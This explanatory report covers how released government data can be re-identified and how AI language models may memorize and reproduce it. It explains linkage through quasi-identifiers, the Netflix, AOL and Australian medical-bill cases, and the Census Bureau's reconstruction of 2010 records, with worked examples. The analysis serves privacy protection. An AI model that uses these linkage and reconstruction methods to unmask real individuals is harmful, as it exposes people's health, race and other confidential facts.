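# Released Government Data, AI Models That Memorize It, and Who Is Responsible for Leaks

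## What do governments release, and how can a record without a name be traced to a person?

Governments collect information about people to run censuses, pay benefits and investigate crimes, and they publish much of it. In the United States, a 2018 law tells federal agencies to publish their data in open, machine-readable formats where they can. Before publishing, officials usually remove names or make the figures less precise. Re-identification means working out which person a record without a name belongs to, and official statisticians have worked on ways to prevent it for about four decades. A newer concern is that companies train AI language models on text from the public web, and these models can retain some of that text, including text that governments published, and reproduce it later.

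### Tables, microdata and documents

The most familiar kind of release is a table of totals. One table from the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau, lists 24,183 Pittsburgh workers who travelled to work by bus or trolley in 2012–2016. The Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) sets this table beside a file of microdata from the same survey. Microdata have one row per person, household or business. The yearly public file covers about 1 percent of the population and has roughly 250 items on each person. One example row describes a 22-year-old woman in Pennsylvania who goes to work by bus or trolley, and the neighbouring rows show that she lives with a 14-year-old boy and a 71-year-old woman. The file has no names or addresses. Researchers value it because they can make their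 own tables, such as one on the incomes of Gulf War veterans, without waiting for the Bureau to design them.

Governments also publish documents such as memos, interview transcripts, emails and case files. Officials protect the people in them by redacting, or blacking out, names and other details. Agencies release many of these documents under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets them withhold personal details when releasing them would be "a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Congress can also order a release, as it did in November 2025 for the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A survey file keeps each fact in a known column, so an official can delete the column of names, but in a transcript a name can appear in any sentence.

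A small total can expose someone even though nobody has a row of their own. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a US interagency body, gives an example table that counts benefit recipients by county and monthly payment. County D has two recipients, and both receive between $40 and $59, so anyone who knows that a neighbour there is on the benefit knows the payment to within $20. Social Security rules forbade tables that narrowed a benefit to an interval of less than $50, so the committee merged county D with county C, which widened the range of possible payments to $20 to $99. Statisticians call this attribute disclosure, because the reader learns a confidential fact about a person already known to be in the table. In identity disclosure, the reader works out whose record it is. With microdata the two nearly always occur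 together, because anyone who finds the right row can read everything else in it.

### Quasi-identifiers and linkage

Finding the right row rarely takes a name. A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a birth date or a postcode, that does not name a person but narrows the field when combined with others. Linkage is the matching of a nameless record to a named source through the details they share. Take an invented health survey, published without names:

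| Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1961 | F | Q4 7 | Diabetes |
| 2 July 1988 | M | Q4 7 | Asthma |
| 2 July 1988 | M | Q4 7 | Depression |
| 30 November 1975 | F | Q4 9 | Hypertension |

And an equally invented membership list from a sports club:

| Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Moss | 14 March 1961 | F | Q4 7 |
| B. Hale | 2 July 1988 | M | Q4 7 |

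Neither file links a name to a diagnosis, but together they suggest that A. Moss has diabetes. B. Hale matches two rows, so a snoop learns only that Hale has asthma or depression. If both rows listed depression, the snoop would learn Hale's diagnosis without knowing which row was Hale's. The woman born in 1975 can't be named from these two files, but another list that includes her could identify her.

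The match for A. Moss is reliable only if no other woman in that postcode has her birth date, which is often the case. Suppose a postcode has 10,000 female residents, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible dates, so about seven in ten of the women would share their date with no other woman in the postcode. If the publisher gives only the year of birth, each woman is one of about 125 with the same year.

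Sampling also makes a match less certain. If a file covers only a small fraction of the population, the one row that fits a neighbour perfectly may describe someone else with the same characteristics who happened to be surveyed. The Federal Committee treats sampling as real protection, but says agencies should still check tables made from samples, especially when some people in them have unusual characteristics.

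Birth date, sex and postcode are the textbook quasi-identifiers, but less obvious details can also identify people. In its 2023 guidance on government data, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a hospital file that lists patients' names, their medical numbers, the room and time of each visit, and the result of a test. Staff delete the names and numbers, but anyone who has a second file of rooms, times and names can match the two and restore the names. The quasi-identifiers here are the room and time, which few people would think of as personal details.

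Whether an attacker can trace a record without a name to a person therefore depends on auxiliary information, meaning whatever the attacker already knows or can find in other sources. The publisher cannot list all of this information. NIST advises agencies against calling such data "anonymized" because nobody can know whether a matching file exists somewhere. It also warns that an agency can rarely recall a release, so a file that is safe against today's sources has to stay safe against sources published later.

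### What the law forbids, and how agencies comply

Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code, the federal census law, bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the information a particular person or business supplied. Under the same section, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page reproduces, the Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and only its sworn staff may look at individual returns. Staff who disclose protected information risk a fine or prison. The section does not set an acceptable level of risk, though every statistic contains some information about the people it counts. In practice, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the federal standard has been that the risk should be very low once a reader combines the release with other public data. Much argument about census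 data starts from the difference between the law's ban and this standard. Title 13 does not cover the Justice Department's case files, which fall under other laws.

Disclosure avoidance refers to the methods a statistical agency uses to keep its publications from revealing individuals. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that binds the Census Bureau, sorts these methods into three families. Coarsening means publishing less detail, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Suppression means withholding particular values. Noise infusion means randomly changing data or statistics before publication.

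Merging counties C and D was coarsening, and blacking out a name in a transcript is suppression. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) uses the term "noise infusion" broadly, to include swapping records between places and using synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the odds of any published result, also works by adding noise. The order, which took effect in June 2026, makes coarsening the preferred method, allows suppression as a last resort and forbids noise infusion in new products.

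Agencies have usually combined these methods. For its public microdata file, the Census Bureau releases only part of the survey sample, strips names and addresses, cuts off extreme values such as very high incomes, and identifies no area smaller than a specially drawn district. It has also swapped a small number of records with similar ones from neighbouring areas.

### How a language model keeps text

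A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's predictions are close to random. After each attempt, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its predictions, and over a great deal of text the predictions improve. The text and data the model learns from are its training corpus. OpenAI draws part of its corpus from openly accessible web pages, and its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size of the company's datasets as trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

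Most of what the model gains this way is general, such as learning that "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible endings. Memorization is narrower and refers to the model's retention of specific training data that it can reproduce. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed the competing definitions in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Some researchers require a word-for-word copy, while others accept a close paraphrase. Still others count a passage as memorized only if a model trained on it can reproduce it and a model that never saw it cannot. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction, treating memorization as the part of a model's recall that a good general command of the language cannot explain. A model that knows English can finish the sentence about turning left, but it can follow a stranger's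 name with the right street address only if it has retained the address or makes a very lucky guess.

Whether this amounts to storing the data is disputed, though the answer makes little difference to a person whose details come out. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of what they learn from, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the textbook. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) takes a different view. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office reasons that if a model outputs a near-exact copy of a training text that was not in the prompt, that text must exist in some form in the weights. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model contains no readable file of sentences, yet OpenAI itself removes duplicate text "to reduce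 the risk of repeating training data".

Xiong and colleagues report that larger models memorize more, and that models are much more likely to memorize text that recurs often in the corpus than rarely repeated text, which they seldom retain. The copies need not be identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes models that piece a passage together from several overlapping versions. A model is therefore unlikely to memorize a single row of a survey file, and much more likely to memorize a name that dozens of websites have copied from a released document.

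Many AI products can search the web when a user asks a question. The software finds a page and copies text from it into the model's input, and the model uses that text to answer. Without search, the model relies on recall, which means it answers only from what it learned in training. The two kinds of answer can look identical on the screen, but a correction affects them differently. If an agency takes a page down, later searches will no longer find it there, but the weights of a model already trained on the page stay the same.

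### From release to harm

For an AI model to expose someone by memorizing a government file that contains no names, four things must happen in order. Someone copies the data into a training corpus, the model memorizes the part about that person, someone gets the model to output that part (which researchers call extraction), and someone links the output to a named person.

Each step can fail. The company may never collect the file, or may filter it out. OpenAI, for example, says it excludes sites that aggregate personal information, and website owners can tell its crawler not to visit. The model may be trained on the record once and retain nothing of it. It may also refuse to answer, as OpenAI trains its models to do when asked for private information about individuals. The final match may fail because no named source shares enough details with the record, or because several people fit.

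The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier steps happened. It can be no higher than the smallest of those four numbers. This is reassuring for any one record, but less so for a file with millions of rows. It is also less reassuring for a record that many sites have copied, because copying makes both collection and retention more likely.

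There are also simpler ways to identify someone. A person can link two files using a search engine, without an AI model. A model with web search can fetch a released file when asked, so it does not need to have memorized it. If an official has missed a name in a document, no linking is needed. In March 2025 the National Archives released records on the assassination of President Kennedy. Haslett and Brennan (2025) reported in *Released JFK files reveal Social Security numbers of former staffers* that the records exposed the Social Security numbers and birth dates of at least two former congressional employees. John Davisson (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, told a congressional task force that the Archives had ordinarily been careful to withhold such details and had earlier searched the Kennedy records for the Social Security numbers of living people.

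The Epstein files contained both kinds of failure. According to Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026), some victims' first names remained in one document and their last names in another, so a reader could link the two using only the released files. *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW, found a transcript in which officials had removed a survivor's name from every page except the last. The Justice Department took down more than 500,000 files within about two weeks of the release, but a public archiving project had already copied them.

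## How often has re-identification of released data worked?

Researchers and reporters have identified people in hospital files, medical bills, film ratings and search logs released without names. Published success rates range from 2 in 15,000 records to 99.98 percent, largely because they measure different things.

### Unique, matched and confirmed

A record is unique in a file if no other row has the same combination of details. A proposed match pairs a record with one named person in another source. A match is confirmed only when someone who knows the answer, such as the person concerned or the agency that holds the names, verifies it.

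Many records that are unique in a released file are never linked to a person. If the file is a sample, it may leave out someone else with the same details. *The Illusory Privacy Problem* (2011), from the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, adds that the person an attacker is looking for may not be in the file.

Suppose a health survey publishes records, without names, for 10,000 of a city's 500,000 residents. Each record gives year of birth, sex, district and occupation, and every combination of these fits exactly five residents. Because the survey covers only one resident in fifty, the other four are usually missing from the file, and about 9,200 of the records are unique. A snoop buys a marketing list with names and the same four details for a fifth of the city. For about 3,800 of the unique records, exactly one name on the list fits, and the snoop proposes that name as a match.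 But five residents fit each record, so only about 760 of the matches are right, and the snoop can't tell which from the data alone. If the snoop phones 100 of the matched people and they answer honestly, about 20 will confirm the match.

92 percent of the rows are unique, 38 percent have a proposed match, fewer than 8 percent have a correct match and 0.2 percent have a confirmed match. With one more detail that distinguished the five residents, the snoop would propose only about 2,000 matches, and all of them would be correct.

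### The Massachusetts match

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for a prominent politician in a file of insurance claims. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released the file, which covered about 135,000 patients, with birth dates, sex and postcodes but no names. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details alongside names. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six voters shared the politician's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

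In *A Critical Re-examination of Health Data Identification Risks*, the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012) disputes that the voter list proved the patient was the politician. He points out that the list held 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so an unregistered man with the same birth date could have been the patient. Census figures suggest that about 174 men of the politician's age lived in the postcode. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared the politician's is (364/365)^173, or about 62 percent. A lower estimate of 150 men gives 66 percent.

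This calculation overstates the doubt, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35 percent of the city's adults were not on the list. If that held for this group, only about 60 men remained in question, and the chance that none of them shared the birthday was about 85 percent.

Barth-Jones has a stronger argument about the news coverage. The politician had collapsed at a public event, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the date and the tests. Anyone who knew those facts could have picked out the record without a voter list, and an ordinary patient would have been much harder to find.

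Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, went on to estimate from summaries of the 1990 census that the three details would single out 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure fell to 53 percent with the town in place of the postcode, and to 18 percent with the county. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 63 percent for 2000 and 61 percent for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected that it came partly from the 1990 postcode tables, which grouped ages into five-year bands. The two estimates are much closer at county level, where Golle found about 15 percent. Golle also found that only 0.2 percent of people were unique in their postcode when the year of birth replaced the full date.

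Both studies only estimate uniqueness in the population, but a later project of Sweeney's matched people to names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 volunteers in a public genome project had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42 percent, and the genome project confirmed 97 percent of those names. The confirmed share of volunteers, about 40 percent, is well below either estimate of uniqueness, probably because public records leave many people out.

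### Hospital files and local news

News coverage may have made the Massachusetts match possible, and the same approach might work on people who are not famous, because local papers routinely report who went to hospital after a crash. Sweeney tested this on a file of nearly all 2011 hospital stays in Washington State, which the state sold for $50. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, reports that 35 of 81 people in news stories each matched exactly one hospital record, and that a reporter who contacted patients found the matches correct.

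Yoo and colleagues then repeated the test in two other states. In Maine, 69 of 244 people in the news each matched a single record, and in Vermont, 16 of 47 did. They assumed that these 85 matches were as accurate as Washington's, but did not contact the patients to confirm them.

The Maine study also shows that a record can be unique on a few details and still be matched to the wrong person. The combination of age, sex, home town, hospital and quarter of the year was unique for 54 percent of the hospital records. When the researchers searched on those five details alone, 47 people from the news each matched exactly one record. They then compared the injury in each news story with the diagnosis in the record, and only 26 of the matches held up. The other 21, nearly half, pointed to somebody else's record.

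### Medical bills and taxi journeys

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published online the publicly funded medical and prescription bills of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, for 1984 to 2014. It had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and of suppliers such as doctors, removed some rare events and shifted dates by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague report in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that within weeks they found a way to reverse the encryption of the supplier numbers. The department then took the file offline.

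New York City made a similar mistake with taxi records it released in 2014. It replaced drivers' licence numbers with scrambled codes, but each number always produced the same code, and there were so few possible numbers that a software developer could scramble them all and recover the originals. Better scrambling would not have hidden the journeys. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, list taxi journeys among the supposedly anonymous data in which researchers have singled out individuals.

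The Australian patients faced the same problem, since their bills could identify them even without the identity numbers. One of the researchers searched the file for herself. It held 17,310 women with her year of birth. Adding the years in which two of her children were born narrowed these to 59, and adding her home state narrowed them to 23. None matched her children's exact birth dates, so she was not in the file. If she had been, a few facts of the kind found in an online biography would have singled her out.

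Even after the department shifted the dates, more than 55,000 mothers in the file had a pattern of childbirth dates that no other woman of the same age shared. Shifts of up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them with unique patterns, and would have made the data unsuitable for many studies of pregnancy.

The researchers also searched for public figures, using births, operations and sports injuries reported online. Forty-three searches produced seven unique matches, of which Culnane and colleagues judge three or four likely to be right. Since the file covered a tenth of the population, about four of the 43 people should have been in it. One record seemed to fit a public figure with a rare disease. The researchers found that this match was false by checking national statistics, which showed that four people of similar age in the same state had taken the test for the disease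 at about the same time.

According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), however, the Australian privacy commissioner's office found that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the law, and the government proposed making it a crime to re-identify such data.

### Film ratings and search queries

Two of the best-known cases concern companies' data. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed names but kept film titles, ratings and dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find their own records, because the file was a small sample and the company had altered some of the data.

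*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that subscribers could be re-identified in the film ratings Netflix had released. Each subscriber had rated only a tiny fraction of the available films, so two people's lists rarely looked alike. The method scores each record by how well it fits what the attacker knows about someone. Films that few people have rated count for more than popular ones, and small errors in ratings or dates have little effect on the score. The method proposes a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores.

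The researchers tested the method by drawing records from the Netflix file and treating a few ratings from each as the attacker's knowledge. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, the method singled out 99 percent of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it singled out 68 percent. When the researchers deleted the target's record, the method usually found no match, so releasing only a sample of records gave less protection than Netflix had suggested.

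The 99 percent figure measures how distinctive the records are to someone who already has the right facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested their method with outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a website where people review films. The test produced two candidate matches. The best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Both matches are very strong, but the researchers had no way to confirm them.

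Re-identifying an AOL user did not require such a method. In 2006 AOL, an internet company, published the searches of more than 650,000 users with a number in place of each name. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) explains that the company left the text of the searches unchanged. One user had searched for her own name and town, and New York Times reporters found her and confirmed the match with her. AI agents have since repeated both the Netflix and AOL attacks.

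### Does releasing only a sample protect people?

Netflix made a common argument about sampling, that anyone named can plausibly deny the match because the record may be somebody else's. Rocher and colleagues tried to measure how much protection this gives. Their statistical model uses a partial file to estimate how common each combination of details is in the whole population. If a combination has probability *p* and the population has *n* people, the chance that a person with those details is unique is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). A match to that person is more likely to be correct than the person is to be unique, because when two people fit, a guess between them is still right half the time. If *p* is one in a million and the population is a million, the chance of being unique is about 37 percent and the chance of a correct match is about 63 percent.

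The model estimates a 58 percent chance that the Massachusetts politician was unique on postcode, birth date and sex, and a 77 percent chance that the match was right. Adding the number of children would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8 percent. The model also did well on populations where Rocher and colleagues knew who was unique. When it rated a person more than 95 percent likely to be unique, it was wrong about one time in fifteen, even after training on a 1 percent sample.

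The study is best known for its estimate that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. The underlying calculation estimates how many people in Massachusetts are unique on those details. It assumes an attacker who already knows all 15 details about a named person, and does not measure how often attackers do. The result still weakens the defence of plausible deniability, because for many people the attacker can estimate how likely a match is to be right, and it is often close to certain.

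### The sceptics' count

El Emam and colleagues searched the research literature up to October 2010 for attacks that had actually re-identified people, not just estimated the risk. They found 14, and 11 included some check that the matches were right. On average the attacks re-identified about a quarter of the records, but many were small, and the plausible range was 5 to 48 percent.

Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data that the publisher had de-identified to a recognised standard. In one, British researchers linked a census sample to a household survey and found 219 unique matches, and the review lists eight confirmed matches. The other tested the Safe Harbor standard in US health privacy rules, which took effect in 2003. Safe Harbor requires publishers to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, every part of a date except the year, and at least the last two digits of a postcode.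 Researchers commissioned by the US health department correctly identified 2 of about 15,000 patients, or 0.013 percent. The Massachusetts claims file, the AOL searches and the Netflix ratings would all have failed Safe Harbor.

El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to judge whether de-identification works. They warned that unpublished attacks could shift the average either way, since failed attacks are less likely to be published and malicious attackers would hide successful ones. In *Correction* (2015), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that the lead author had founded a de-identification company and that all the co-authors did paid consulting in the field. The review remains influential, and *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?* (2025) still relies on it, though the review predates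 the Census Bureau's test attack on its own 2010 tables.

A single test is weak support for a standard, and later work gives higher figures. Yoo and colleagues cut the Maine and Vermont files down to what Safe Harbor allows and ran their search again. Eight of the 244 people in Maine (3 percent) and five of the 47 in Vermont (11 percent) still matched one record, though again nobody confirmed the matches. The health department's researchers tried to name everyone in a file, whereas Yoo and colleagues began with people whom a newspaper had already reported to be in hospital. People in the second group face a higher risk under the same rules.

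The standard also protects only data that meet it. The federal rules apply to hospitals and insurers but do not bind the states. According to Yoo and colleagues, 33 US states sold or shared their hospital files in 2013, and only three of them removed as much information as those rules require.

### Auxiliary information accumulates

Barth-Jones argues that Safe Harbor has made attacks like Sweeney's hopeless. Among the 1.25 million people in the Boston area covered by the postcode prefix 021, no one has a unique combination of sex and year of birth. In 2007 testimony, Sweeney estimated that 0.04 percent of people nationwide are unique on sex, year of birth and postcode prefix. But these figures assume the attacker knows only those three facts. Safe Harbor leaves diagnoses in the file, and Yoo and colleagues used them to narrow the candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that no fixed list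 of quasi-identifiers can be complete, because any column may serve as one for somebody who knows its value.

Culnane and colleagues share NIST's concern about information that appears after a release, but private organizations already hold some data that would help an attacker. Of the 2.1 million patients with Australian records for 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique yearly total of government medical benefits, and almost everyone was unique when several years of totals were combined. A health insurer could use its customers' claims to find them in the file by these totals, without telling anyone.

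Barth-Jones replies that many apparent matches will be wrong because real lists are full of mistakes, people move, and some people never appear on any list. This is a good argument about addresses, which go out of date, but a weaker one about the dates of births and operations, which don't change.

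## What did the Census Bureau find when it attacked its own 2010 tables?

The attacks on hospital files, medical bills and film ratings all began with individual records. Statistical agencies long treated tables of totals as safer, and the Census Bureau's rules for the 2010 census reflected this. The Bureau released individual records for only a 10 percent sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but it published tables of totals for every census block, the smallest area it uses. Some blocks have a single resident. The Bureau made both products from the same confidential file. In 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved that anyone with enough accurate totals can rebuild the records behind them, and Bureau staff later tried this on their own 2010 tables.

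### Solving a block of three people

Reconstruction means working out individual records from published tables. Each total gives an equation that the records must satisfy, and with enough equations only one set of records fits.

In an invented block with three residents, whose ages are all in whole years, the tables give a mean age of 28 and a median age of 36, and count two females and one male. The mean is 28, so the three ages add up to 84. The middle resident is 36, so the ages of the youngest and oldest add up to 48. The oldest must be at least 36, so the youngest is at most 12. That leaves 13 possible pairs of ages, from 0 and 48 to 12 and 36. The male could be the youngest, middle or oldest resident, which makes 38 different sets of residents once a duplicate is removed, and a snoop has no way to choose among them.

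Now suppose another table gives the mean age of the two females as 38. Their ages add up to 76, so the male is 84 − 76 = 8. The 36-year-old must then be female, and the other female is 76 − 36 = 40. Adding this one average leaves only one possible set of residents, a boy of 8 and two women of 36 and 40.

### What the Bureau rebuilt

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of those sets to rebuild the census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) of each of the 308.7 million people counted. All of the researchers did this work as Bureau employees or contractors.

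The block tables contain counts, which are easier to work with than means and medians. The tables allow 9,576 combinations of sex, age band, race and ethnicity. The unknowns are the numbers of residents in each block with each combination, and every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. Software searches for whole numbers that produce all the published counts.

More than one set of residents might fit a block's tables, so the researchers calculated how far any two solutions for a block could differ. In the invented block, before the females' mean age was published, two solutions could disagree about all three residents. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, only one set of residents fitted the tables. These blocks are mostly small and hold 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Nationwide, at most 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records could differ from the file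 behind the tables.

An outsider can run the same check on public data to learn which blocks are certain. Using more tables also makes more blocks certain. An earlier run with 32 sets of tables solved 65 percent of blocks exactly, and adding two sets on race extended the exact solutions to another 14 million people.

Abowd and colleagues show the result for one block of 16 residents, 12 of them Black and four white. Only one man on the block was 67 to 69, and the tables are consistent only if he was white and not Hispanic. Anyone who knew his name, address and age could learn his race and ethnicity by combining the tables, although no single table described him in full.

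"Exactly" needs two qualifications. First, the block-level tables give single years of age only up to 21, then bands of two to five years, with everyone 85 and over in one band. Second, the attack rebuilt the file the Bureau had used to make its tables, in which it had already swapped some households between areas. When the researchers compared the rebuilt records with people's actual answers, 91.9 percent agreed by age band and 46.6 percent by exact age. In blocks with fewer than ten people, where swapping was heaviest, 74 percent agreed by age band.

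The rebuilt file broke the Bureau's rules for microdata because it covered everyone, not just a sample, and gave each person's census block. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), Bureau researchers and outside co-authors argue that this alone shows the protection failed. It does show that the Bureau's rules for tables and microdata were inconsistent, but a critic could reply that the microdata rules were too strict. To find out whether anyone was exposed, the researchers had to link the records to names.

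### Two sets of match rates

The researchers linked the rebuilt records, by block, sex and age, to two files that included names. The first combined marketing data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37 percent of its usable records agreed with the census on the person, block, sex and age band. The second took people's identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census returns, to imitate an attacker with nearly perfect outside information. Each proposed match attached the race and ethnicity in a rebuilt record to a person, and the researchers confirmed the match if it agreed with that person's census answers.

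The Bureau announced earlier match rates in 2019 and explained them in a 2021 court declaration. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, report that 45 percent of the population had a proposed match with the marketing data and 16.85 percent a confirmed one. For an attacker with census-quality data, the blog post *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives about 238 million proposed and 180 million confirmed matches. The published study gives higher numbers. For the marketing data, it reports 57.9 percent proposed and 23.9 percent confirmed, but these are shares of the named file, so the table below converts them to shares of the whole population.

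| | Earlier run | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing data: proposed | 45% | 54% |
| Marketing data: confirmed | 17% | 22% |
| Share of proposed matches that were right | 38% | 41% |
| Census-quality data: proposed | 77% | 87% |
| Census-quality data: confirmed | 58% | 68% |
| Share of proposed matches that were right | 75% | 78% |

Abowd and colleagues describe their results as refinements of the earlier ones. The matching rule probably explains much of the rise. According to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022), the earlier run accepted ages within a year of each other, while the published study accepts any two ages in the same band. The share of matches that were correct hardly changed. But neither set of rates separates what the tables revealed from what good guessing would have achieved.

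### How well does guessing do?

Ruggles and Van Riper made that objection to the earlier run. The Bureau had reported that 46.48 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity, but had not compared this with random guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with the national mix of ages and sexes, drew 10,000 random combinations of age and sex, and found that 52.6 percent matched someone on the block. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8 percent of people, so they expected about 40.9 percent of records to match on everything by chance. They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was three times higher in large blocks, where chance matches are more common, than in small ones, where reconstruction should work best.

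Jarmin and colleagues reply that the simulation lets many guesses match the same person. Under this method, an attacker who guessed that everyone in the country was a 50-year-old woman would score 57 percent, although such women were less than 1 percent of the population. The Bureau's method matches each real person to at most one guess.

The criticism is correct, but accounting for it removes only some of the chance matches. In a block of 250 people spread evenly over 200 combinations of age and sex, a single random guess matches someone 71 percent of the time. If the guesser must fill in all 250 residents and can match each real person only once, about 52 percent of the guesses still match.

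The results for small blocks are better evidence for the Bureau. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses matched on age and sex 2.6 percent of the time, while the reconstruction matched on all the variables about 20 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20 percent to the age bands, since someone who knows a five-year band will guess the exact year one time in five. But this explanation assumes that the reconstruction got nearly everything else right, and they themselves say that the tables can be rearranged almost perfectly into individual records with ages in bands.

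A swapping experiment also counts against the view that most matches were due to chance. Ruggles and Van Riper noted that when the Bureau swapped half of all households in a trial, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. In the published study, swapping half the households cut agreement with people's real answers much further, from 92 to 63 percent by age band and from 47 to 33 percent by exact age. If chance had produced most of the matches, this second drop should have been small.

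Francis tested a simpler guess that needs only an address: assume the person shares the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This guess covered 98 percent of people and was right 75 percent of the time on average. The Bureau's attack was right equally often but covered 85 percent. The guess worked just as well on a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau had added noise to test its remedy for 2020. Francis argued that if guessing a neighbour's race from the block is a breach of privacy, the remedy does not stop it, and if it is not a breach, the Bureau's attack had not measured one.

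Jarmin and colleagues object that Francis grouped blocks by how uniform they were while the Bureau grouped them by size, and that swapping and filling in missing people made blocks look more uniform than they were. But when Abowd and colleagues made their own comparison, excluding people whose records the Bureau had filled in, the simple guess was about as accurate as the reconstruction. With the marketing data, the guess was right for 45.9 percent of proposed matches and the reconstruction for 41.2 percent. With census-quality data, the guess was right for 76.6 percent and the reconstruction for 77.9 percent. Francis was therefore right that the national rates do not demonstrate a leak.

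### People who differ from their neighbours

The guess fails for anyone whose race or ethnicity is unusual on the block. If nine residents are white and the tenth is Asian, a guesser who always says "white" is wrong about the tenth. Abowd and colleagues propose testing such cases by deleting a person's record, publishing the tables again and checking whether an attacker could still infer the same thing. The attacker could still infer a white resident's race, so that inference comes from general knowledge about the neighbourhood. The attacker could not infer the Asian resident's race, because without that record the tables would show no Asian residents on the block.

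Repeating this for every American would take too much computing, so the researchers instead looked at people who lived in a block with only one solution, differed from its most common race and ethnicity, and were the only person there of their sex and age band. With census-quality data, there were 3.4 million such people. The attack proposed matches for 2.42 million of them, and 2.30 million of those matches, or 95 percent, were correct. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5 percent of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right 20 percent of the time. With the marketing data, there were 908,000 such people. The attack proposed matches for 587,000 of them, and about 95 percent were again correct.

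According to the study's abstract, an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95 percent accuracy. The 95 percent applies only to people for whom the attack found a match. Across all 3.4 million, the attack was right for about 68 percent, and swapping seems to account for most of the rest. The reconstruction gives exactly as many proposed matches as the Bureau's swapped file, which an attacker would not have, so reconstructing records from the tables lost no proposed matches. Swapping therefore hid nearly three in ten of the most exposed people, but left the others almost as exposed as if the Bureau had published the swapped file.

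An outside attacker's confidence in an unusual record would probably be lower than the study's 95 percent. The marketing-data figure includes only people the companies had placed in the right block, 106 million of 287 million records, and an attacker could not tell which ones those were. The researchers also used confidential answers to decide who differed from the neighbours. An attacker sees only who looks different in the rebuilt file, and swapping may have put some of those households on the block. But the researchers tested the guessers on the same people, so these conditions do not explain the gap between 20 and 95 percent.

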